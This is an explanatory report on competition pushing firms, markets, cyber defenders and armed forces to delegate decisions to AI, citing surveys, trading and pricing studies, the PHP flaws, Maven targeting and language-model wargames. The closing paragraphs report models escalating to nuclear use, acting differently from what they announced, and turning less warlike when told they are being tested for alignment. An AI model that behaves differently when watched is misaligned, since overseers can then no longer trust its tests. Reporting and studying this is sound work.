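Other experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers most. In one study reviewed in *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI in university teaching, inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. The paper offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. Weaker users gain when AI supplies expertise they lack or gives reliably good answers on the task. They can lose when they must judge for themselves which answers to accept.

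The Kenyan owners made every decision themselves, so the experiment tested AI assistance but not delegation to AI. A weak owner might do better if a more capable system chose among the suggestions, but might lose more if it chose badly and nobody was there to stop it.

### How often firms let AI act alone

Many firms that use AI for advice still refuse to let it act. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May survey of 60 technology executives at American wholesale, retail and construction companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. All of the wholesalers and 90 percent of the retailers limited AI agents to looking up information. No company fully allowed agents to act on their own, and only 5 percent of the retailers let them act even with human approval. Inexperience does not explain the wholesalers' caution, since they already used AI for 35 of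 the 75 tasks in the survey. They were also the most likely to want partly autonomous systems within five years.

The survey is small, so each industry's percentages may be based on about twenty companies. But the Census data support the same conclusion, since 66 percent of American firms that use AI use it only to support people's work.

Financial firms seem to have gone further. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93 percent of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58 percent of all the firms surveyed. The software company Dynatrace polled more than 900 senior leaders in charge of AI agents and found that only 13 percent of organisations used fully autonomous ones, according to Quinn, in *Only 13% of Firms Use Fully Autonomous AI*.

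These figures are compatible if "autonomy" covers everything from sorting emails to approving loans. The Bank of England measured autonomy more carefully in 2024 by asking British financial firms about each use of AI separately. The Stack reports that 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions and another 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, mostly in functions where mistakes have a limited impact. Those answers are now old, but according to Whittaker, the Bank has been running a new survey, with results due by the end of 2026.

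The share of chief product officers who refused to give AI agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 to 63.3 percent between August and November 2025 (PYMNTS, 2026). But in July 2025, only 6 percent of 603 business and technology leaders said they fully trusted agents to run core processes (Fortune, 2025). So for most important decisions outside finance and technology, a firm that keeps people in charge is still doing what its rivals do.

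### Whether a person in the loop helps

That could change if human involvement makes decisions worse. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, mostly older systems that sort cases into categories. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the effect of combining a person with an AI system depended on which was stronger. Where the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, a measure of how widely performance varies. Where the AI system was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

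The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, from which they drew 1,955 measured effects. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, even with more capable models.

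*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and models separately predicted how new business ventures would perform. Averaging the best human forecaster's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model's predictions alone. The tournament does not show what people and models could have achieved by working together.

These experiments support delegation where an AI system is clearly better than the people who check it. A firm must still find out where that is true, and average performance can be a poor guide to what mistakes cost. Suppose an ordering system gets 95 of every 100 supermarket orders right. A buyer who reviews the orders corrects three of the five mistakes but spoils six good orders, leaving only 92 right. If each spoiled order costs $50 and each corrected mistake would have cost $1,000, the review costs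 $300 but saves $3,000. A firm that looked only at accuracy would mistakenly remove the buyer.

A firm can also divide the work between people and AI, rather than remove the person or have one check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The evidence is a correlation across very different experiments, and their own checks of the AI agents' work were small, but the finding fits the supermarket case. The buyer could leave routine orders to the system and decide only those for holidays, new products or sudden shortages. The firm would still delegate most orders, but it would keep human judgement where it is most valuable.

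### Software

Software development comes closest to a business in which firms must delegate to AI to survive. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how he moved Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. With one engineer supervising, Claude converted about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading that many lines at one a second would take more than 13 hours, so no person can have judged each change.

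*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. At $200,000 a year each, five engineers would have cost between $1 million and $2 million over that time.

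Both companies have an interest in such stories, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. Rewrites also suit AI agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. Engineers can check the new program by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results, but they can't check a decision about which product to build this way.

Founders also report large savings on other work. Buteau summarises a survey of 199 technology founders by Colaiacovo and Koning. Those who had formally built AI into their workflows estimated that they would need 91 percent more employees without it, compared with 24 percent for those who used it informally. If the first group is right, 52 people now do the work of 100. A rival that pays 100 people could not match their prices for long, because wages are a software company's main cost. But these are the founders' own guesses,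 and Imas judges in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that it is too early for coding agents to show up in productivity figures.

Competition may already be passing some of the gains from AI on to customers. Yu and colleagues found that deep AI integration was associated with profit margins about 5 points higher among technology companies, compared with 12.6 points higher elsewhere. They suggest competitive pressure and heavy AI spending as possible reasons for the difference. If competition is passing on the gains, a software company could lose a great deal by refusing AI even though it would gain little by adopting it along with everyone else.

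The speed of these projects also helps companies that start late. If an engineer and an AI system can rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days, a company that held back for a year can buy the same model and rebuild its product quickly. It may still have lost customers by then, and it would lack its rivals' experience of managing agents. In software, refusing AI permanently therefore looks far more dangerous than waiting for others to find the mistakes.

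### What happens to firms that refuse

There is no direct evidence that refusing AI destroys firms. As of early December 2026, no one has published an estimate of how many firms have closed or lost market share because they refused to use AI, let alone because they used it without delegating decisions to it. Surveys of executives are a poor way to find out, because firms that have closed do not answer them. Many firms that do not use AI never refused it. They may have little use for it, so their results do not show what happens to a firm that turns down a real advantage.

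*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 American firms to records of their workforces. Headcount at the heaviest spenders grew by roughly 10 percent after they adopted AI, while the lightest spenders saw no significant change. If sales grew in line with headcount, a single gain of that size would raise the heavy spenders' share of a market split evenly between the two groups from 50 to about 52 percent. Only a gain that repeated year after year would drive the light spenders out. Some of the heavy spenders may also have been about to grow anyway.

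Firms that refuse AI can be harmed even if adopters gain little, because adopters may have passed their savings on in lower prices that refusers must match. To test this, researchers would have to check whether firms that did not adopt AI do worse where their rivals use more of it.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes checking whether firms whose work is little exposed to AI do worse as their rivals in the same industry and province become more exposed. If they do, the rivals are probably taking their business. So far the method has been tried only on simulated firms, for which the researchers had set the true gains and losses.

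## Trading, pricing and cyber defence

In share trading, and sometimes in defence against hackers, a decision that waits for a person can come too late to be useful, whereas a supermarket buyer has time to check the daily milk order. These fields offer the best evidence that competition can force firms to delegate decisions to software, although much of that software is far simpler than a frontier model.

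### The race to trade on stale prices

The same share often trades in many places. In 2021 the United States had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues. Firms called market makers post standing offers to buy and sell shares on these venues, and earn the spread, which is the gap between the two prices. When a share's price moves on one exchange, the offers on the others are out of date until the firms cancel them, and traders call these offers stale quotes.

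Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when a price change elsewhere makes it worth £10.02. The market maker rushes to cancel, and five rivals rush to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so only the first of the six firms succeeds. If they are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-six chance of cancelling in time and otherwise loses two pence a share. It covers the expected loss by widening its spread, at ordinary investors' expense.

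Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the exchanges' rules for the race to trade faster. Even if every firm sees the same public news at the same instant and owns identical equipment, one of them still gets the trade. A tiny lead is therefore worth paying for, however fast everyone already is. They give the example of Spread Networks, which spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

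They also measured one such race, between a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, which trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. From 2005 to 2011, competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7, so firms had to be faster to win, but the profit on each opportunity hardly changed. By their estimate, the race was worth about $75 million a year.

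When rival firms both spend on speed, their spending cancels out. Suppose two equally fast firms share a yearly prize of £10 million, and a faster link costs £3 million a year. If only one firm buys the link, it wins every race and earns £7 million instead of £5 million, while its rival earns nothing. The rival therefore buys one too, which makes the firms equally fast again but leaves each with only £2 million. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the earlier two-firm game, except that here a firm that falls behind earns nothing.

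### How large the races are

Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, so for years nobody could count the traders who lost a race or even be sure that a race had taken place. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They analysed 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

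The winner of a race most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Light travels at most three kilometres in that time, which helps to explain why trading firms pay to put their computers next to the exchange's. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, at least 25,000 times the winning margin. In about 4 percent of races, the margin was so small that random variation in the exchange's systems let a message that had arrived second win.

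Britain's hundred largest listed companies averaged 537 races a day in each company's shares, about one a minute, and these races made up 22 percent of trading volume. The average prize was only about £2, and six firms won 82 percent of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that the sums at stake in share markets worldwide come to about $5 billion a year. The global figure is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015, so it is a better guide to the scale of the problem than to the current total.

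A firm that wants to win these races has to delegate every trade to software. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software, but its competitors did not go back to human traders, who would have been too slow. Few investors need to enter the races, though. A pension fund that holds shares for ten years can let a person choose them and accept the 50 pence cost.

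The winning programs also rely little on advanced AI. They follow simple rules that people write in advance, and some firms build these rules directly into hardware to save time. A frontier model that took a second to answer would be even slower than a person. Stronger models may help firms design trading strategies, but slowing their release would do almost nothing to reduce competition over speed.

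Automated trading has been good for investors overall. Aquilina and colleagues credit the move from human to electronic markets with clearly reducing trading costs. But competing over the last few millionths of a second is wasteful, because the faster firm gains at a slower firm's expense without making prices more useful to anyone else.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

One way exchanges can reduce the reward for speed is to use a speed bump, a short delay on incoming orders. The American exchange IEX uses 350 millionths of a second. A speed bump works only if something is exempt from the delay, because delaying every message equally would leave them in the same order. An exchange can let market makers cancel at once while their rivals' orders wait, or, as IEX does, it can update the prices of certain orders itself during the delay. A head start of 350 millionths of a second is much larger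 than the advantage of a rival who is 10 millionths faster.

Budish and colleagues prefer batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them together at a single price. This weakens the race for speed.

- A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news breaks in the last 10 millionths of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.
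- Firms that see the news in the same interval have to compete on price. If several of them know that the £10.00 share is worth £10.02, they bid against each other until the price is close to £10.02, and the slow seller keeps most of the gain.

Batching delays trades by up to a tenth of a second, which a pension fund would never notice. Budish and colleagues also told the US futures regulator that batching should make sudden small crashes less likely, because market makers would offer to trade larger amounts.

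Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent. They divide the cost of the races, about 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the value traded, by the average spread of just over 3 hundredths. The 17 percent is an estimate of what a perfect remedy would save, since nobody had tried one in that market.

Speed bumps have had mixed results in practice. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted some orders from market makers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that trading became more expensive across the Canadian market, because market makers on Alpha could avoid well-informed traders and leave the other exchanges to deal with them. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by Bank of Canada researchers, examined the same change and found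 no effect on costs in the market as a whole. A delay on one exchange may therefore move the problem elsewhere. Batch auctions can work in a large market, since Taiwan's stock exchange ran them every few seconds until March 2020, but the exchange then chose to switch to continuous trading.

Exchanges have a reason to avoid the reform, since they sell fast data and space near their computers to the firms in the race. A regulator could require every exchange to adopt it. Aquilina and colleagues report that regulators in many countries had investigated high-speed trading without reaching a broad consensus on what to do.

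### When both petrol stations use software

Delegation can also spread because it suits the competing firms. Petrol stations change their prices often, and software that sets those prices became widely available in Germany around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost.

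No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software became available. A station might have adopted the software because its prospects were already improving, which would make the software seem more profitable than it was. To allow for this, they relied on adoption decisions made at brand headquarters, which an individual station did not control.

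Assad and colleagues reported in a December 2020 version of the study that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, average margins did not change when one station adopted algorithmic pricing. When both adopted it, margins rose by 28 percent, according to Assad and colleagues' working paper of the same year. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, that rise would bring the margin to about 10.2 cents and add €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

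The pattern suggests that the two programs weakened competition. If they had only predicted demand better, a station with no rivals should have gained from the software too. A station manager who cuts the price by two cents may win customers for several hours before the rival across the road responds. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the cut wins almost no customers and the manager has little reason to make it. Prices can then stay high without any agreement between the owners. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say in a separate article that adoption "may have softened competition".

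The study gives little evidence that the second station had to adopt to survive. The unchanged average could combine a loss at one station with a gain at the other, but there is no sign that a single adopter ruined its neighbour. Both stations did better once both had delegated, because drivers paid more. Unlike firms in a speed race, the owners would not want a common limit. A government would have to impose one on behalf of drivers, and laws against price-fixing are hard to apply when competitors have made no agreement.

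A supermarket with one local rival could end up in the same position if both let software set their prices. The two would then be competing less, even if the supermarket's managers described using the software as keeping up with the competition.

### From a software flaw to an attack

In cyber defence, the competitor is an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before the defender fixes it. Once someone finds a flaw, developers have to write a fix and the people who run the software have to install it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. AI can speed up finding flaws and turning them into attacks far more than it speeds up installing fixes on millions of computers.

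Defenders can have very little time to install a fix. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, a popular system for building websites, released an emergency fix for a security flaw, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. The security company Patchstack attributed the speed to a division of labour among attackers, so AI may be only part of the reason.

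Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, caused much greater alarm in October. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history of the first flaw up to the fix. The count of affected services in the last row comes from the monitoring company Censys, as Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*.

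| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees the first signs of the problem, but nobody finds a way to attack it |
| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying problem |
| 20 October | Identifying details leak two days before the planned announcement |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes early |
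| 22 October | About 41 million internet-facing services run affected versions, and 1 million run a fixed one |

Twelve days into the audit, a problem that had seemed theoretical for two years proved dangerous. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). OpenAI credits frontier AI with finding the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). But if two teams could report the same problem on the same day, an attacker with similar tools might not have been far behind. Amazon later found attempted attacks dating from 17 October, four days before the fix.

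People took much longer to repair the flaw than to show that it was dangerous. PHP's security team had considered several fixes since 2024, each with drawbacks, and its habit of deciding by consensus had stalled the work for months. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure". The repair became the top priority on 11 August, but the release took another 71 days. The team has come to depend on AI to check and group incoming reports, more than 100 of which had proved unusable since July, but a person still makes every decision and works on every fix.

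Security agencies told organisations to install the fixes immediately or disconnect their systems (Kelly, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026). Some Japanese banks went offline. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, 2026). By 26 October a researcher had recorded successful attacks on decoy servers that he had made easy to break into. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of widespread success on real systems.

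In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. Fast repairs cannot explain the first quiet days, because almost every affected service was still unrepaired on 22 October. Greig's experts offered a better explanation: most of the attack programs in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions. They warned that this protection would not last. Hasty repairs also carry risks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that on 19 November PHP had to repair seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for the October problem.

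Ninety minutes is long enough for a person to approve an emergency repair, provided someone with the authority to do so is awake. The winning margin in a trading race, by contrast, is 10 millionths of a second. An organisation with thousands of servers, or with nobody on duty at night, would need software that blocks suspicious traffic or installs repairs without waiting for a person's approval. The organisation can decide in advance which actions to automate and which, such as disconnecting a bank, to leave to a person.

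### Early access for defenders

A developer can also give defenders a stronger model before attackers can get it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It judged that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, so it limited the release to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software.

How much this helps depends on what the model is good at. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that the model made a practical difference in finding them. A model that is good at finding flaws helps defenders who get it first, because they can search their own software and repair it quietly. Skill at exploiting flaws makes every known but unrepaired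 flaw more dangerous, including those just revealed by a published fix.

Defenders can use that skill as well. PHP's developers had known about the 2024 problem but left it unrepaired, partly because nobody could show that an attack was possible. A working demonstration then showed that it was. PHP had also been scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the PHP Foundation credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with making the full danger clear.

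An early-access period also needs to cover the slow human work of repairing flaws and installing fixes, as do waiting periods for AI models in general. About nine weeks separated the limited release of Mythos Preview from the general release of Claude Fable 5. PHP's developers took just over ten weeks to get from a working demonstration of the flaw to a published fix, which website owners then still had to install. Even if someone had discovered the flaw on the first day of a nine-week head start, the fix would have come too late. Less complicated flaws take less time to repair, and Fable 5's safeguard against risky hacking questions presumably gave defenders some extra time.

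Organisations left out of early access, such as small hospitals, cannot use the model to search their software for flaws, though they benefit if their suppliers do. Widening the programme also raises the chance that someone leaks the model or the flaws found with it. The PHP flaws leaked even though the participants tried to keep them secret.

### Who could bind the competitors

A common rule is most promising in trading because an exchange handles every order its customers send and controls when each one takes effect. A trader cannot get round a batch auction by buying a faster cable. The rule also takes away little that is useful to anyone but the firms, so it can be strict without doing much harm. Its weakness is that traders can move to other exchanges unless it applies there too.

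No authority has that kind of control over hackers. A rule that stopped banks from using AI to detect intrusions would leave attackers as fast as before and make the banks easier to rob. Limiting access to the strongest hacking models is more sensible, because it slows attackers while defenders keep working. The benefit lasts only until attackers obtain something equally capable. Armed forces face a similar difficulty when an enemy's speed threatens them.

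A common rule for frontier AI would therefore need an equivalent of the exchange. Without one, the limit would be more like TSX Alpha's speed bump, which traders could avoid by sending orders to another exchange.

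## Governments and armed forces

If competition forces anyone to delegate decisions to AI, it should force armies to. An army can lose far more to an enemy than a supermarket can lose to a rival, and no authority can slow both armies down the way an exchange can slow its traders. Most other parts of the state have no direct rival, although regulators and tax inspectors have to keep up with the firms they supervise.

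### Deciding before the enemy does

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Suppose an army is hunting a mobile missile launcher that drives away ten minutes after firing. The army needs two minutes to detect the launch, six to locate the launcher, three for an officer to approve a strike and three for the weapon to arrive. The total is 14 minutes, so the launcher escapes. If an AI system locates the launcher in one minute instead of six, the total falls to nine, and the army can hit the launcher in time with an officer still approving the strike.

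The enemy then trains its crews to leave after seven minutes. Of the army's remaining delays, the officer's three minutes are the easiest to remove, and removing them would cut the total to six. The enemy can reason the same way. If its launchers will not survive long, it has to fire them at the first sign of an attack, which leaves little time to check whether the sign is real.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Fear that the other will delegate decisions to AI first is enough to make each state delegate, even if neither wants a war or thinks delegation is wise.

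Some defences have long relied on automated decisions because attacks leave people little time to respond. A missile flying just above the sea at 700 metres a second may appear over a ship's horizon 28 kilometres away, 40 seconds before it hits. Since 1980 the US Navy has been fitting ships with Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at such missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Like the programs that win trading races, Phalanx does not need a frontier model.

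### Rare wars and irreversible errors

A supermarket that uses software to order milk learns within days whether the orders were good, and a bad order wastes only some milk. Armies rarely get such feedback on their AI systems, because major wars are uncommon, rivals hide what their own systems can do, and exercises are a poor substitute for an enemy who is trying to deceive the AI.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone. Suppose two nuclear states each have a warning system that falsely reports an attack once every five years. Officers recognise 99 in 100 of these false alarms if they have ten minutes to check, but only 90 if they have two. A state that cuts the check from ten minutes to two would then launch by mistake once every 50 years on average, instead of once every 500. If both states did so, one of them would launch by mistake every 25 years on average, and both would suffer the consequences.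 These rates are invented, but false alarms do happen. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

A state would probably not learn of the danger from experience in time. Over a decade, a state with the ten-minute check has a 98 percent chance of avoiding a mistaken launch, and a state with the two-minute check has an 82 percent chance. Ten years without a mistaken launch are therefore weak evidence that the shorter check is safe.

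Generals also lack evidence that keeping the longer check would lose them a war, and unsure planners tend to assume the worst about the enemy. Fear can therefore lead armed forces to delegate more than any real advantage would justify. Selection among states is also weak, since very few have disappeared through conquest since 1945. A slow army may suffer no harm from its slowness for decades, although the harm may come in the first hour of a war.

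### The Pentagon's strategy

The US government has chosen speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In this memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He describes military AI as a race and tells his staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which means that AI systems may not do quite what their users intend. His main orders are these:

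- The department must be able to put the newest AI models into service within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not a matter of law.
- One project will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

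The 30-day rule makes the pace at which the armed forces adopt models depend on how often developers release them. GPT-5.4 Pro came out 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex, so the department could have received GPT-5.4 Pro before the deadline for installing GPT-5.3 Codex. Even when releases are seven weeks apart, testers have at most 30 days to learn what a model gets wrong. This is the clearest case so far of new models renewing the pressure to adopt. Slower public releases would also slow adoption by the armed forces, unless developers supplied them with unreleased models.

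Hegseth does not order anyone to remove people from decisions to kill. A separate 2023 directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving every target. However, Hegseth orders officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo.

The memo is good evidence of what the American leadership believes, and rival planners may respond to that belief whether or not it is correct. The memo gives no evidence, however, that armies that adopt AI faster win more wars.

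### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in an American army corps that used Maven before 2026, twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. According to Brian Hudson's opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding.

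By then the system was in heavy use. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly took minutes.

In these accounts, the software proposed targets and commanders decided whether to strike them. It is harder to establish how much judgement the commanders exercised. One officer approving a thousand targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, hardly enough to judge any of them, but twenty teams sharing the work would have had nearly half an hour for each. Planners had presumably also chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began.

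The most serious known case is an American airstrike on a primary school in Minab, where a UN mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved. Petraeus may well be right, but it matters more whether that person had the time and information to reject the recommendation. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may now move faster than people can verify it.

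The war is weak evidence that faster decisions bring victory. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Slower targeting might have produced a worse result, but there is no way to test this. The war also doesn't show what happens to an army that refuses to delegate decisions to AI when an equally strong enemy delegates them.

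Faster targeting has not clearly become more careful either. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia when the military was first experimenting with AI. Civilian harm rose after the military began using AI. The rise may have had other causes, but Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

### How people treat a machine's advice

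Keeping a person in the kill chain helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Psychologists call excessive trust in automated advice automation bias, and unjustified distrust of it algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recount in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths in 2003. In 1988, the computer system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

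Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, not officials, respond to such advice. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw an opinion said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could switch their answer.

People with the least background in AI switched 20 percent of the time after advice from the AI system. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people too trusting, though switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

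Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point, comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice 3.9 percent of the time, against 9.0 percent for the others. They estimate rates of about 8 and 18 percent when counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also volunteered for the study and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

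The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that figure is hard to trust. It covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, roughly the number of easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include many rounds in which the system agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

The experiments suggest that training could make human checks more useful, but they do not show that officers can keep up with Maven. The cadets had a picture, ten seconds and nothing at stake, conditions far from those of an officer choosing targets in a war. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. An officer who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may therefore be badly prepared to catch a mistaken one, such as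 a recommendation to strike a school.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models make the decisions for invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but results from newer ones have not been reassuring.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of hostile nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a harsher one to imitate accidents. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

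Players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because a simulated accident made an extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one player took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. It also escalated much further when it had a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. If time pressure makes models more aggressive, a race to decide faster would create the conditions in which they are least safe to rely on.

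Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The games had winners, and in at least one scenario a player was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne did not have people play the same games, though he cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

A simpler test gave very different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) and had eight models choose from fixed lists of actions, about 380,000 times in all. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but the models chose to threaten nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent.

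Repetition could explain part of the gap between these studies. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, so even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to it in nearly half of the games. The rest probably comes from the different models and from rules that rewarded winning.

Inconsistent answers are a more practical problem for a government that wants advice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option at least once but not every time. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might bring the opposite advice. These questions have no human baseline either, so experts might also give inconsistent answers.

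Models may also look more cautious in tests than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 21 to 7 when the instructions began with a sentence announcing a test of alignment with human values, and all 20 models became less willing. The announcement was unusually blunt, but a defence ministry that tests a model openly could still get a more warlike model than it expected.

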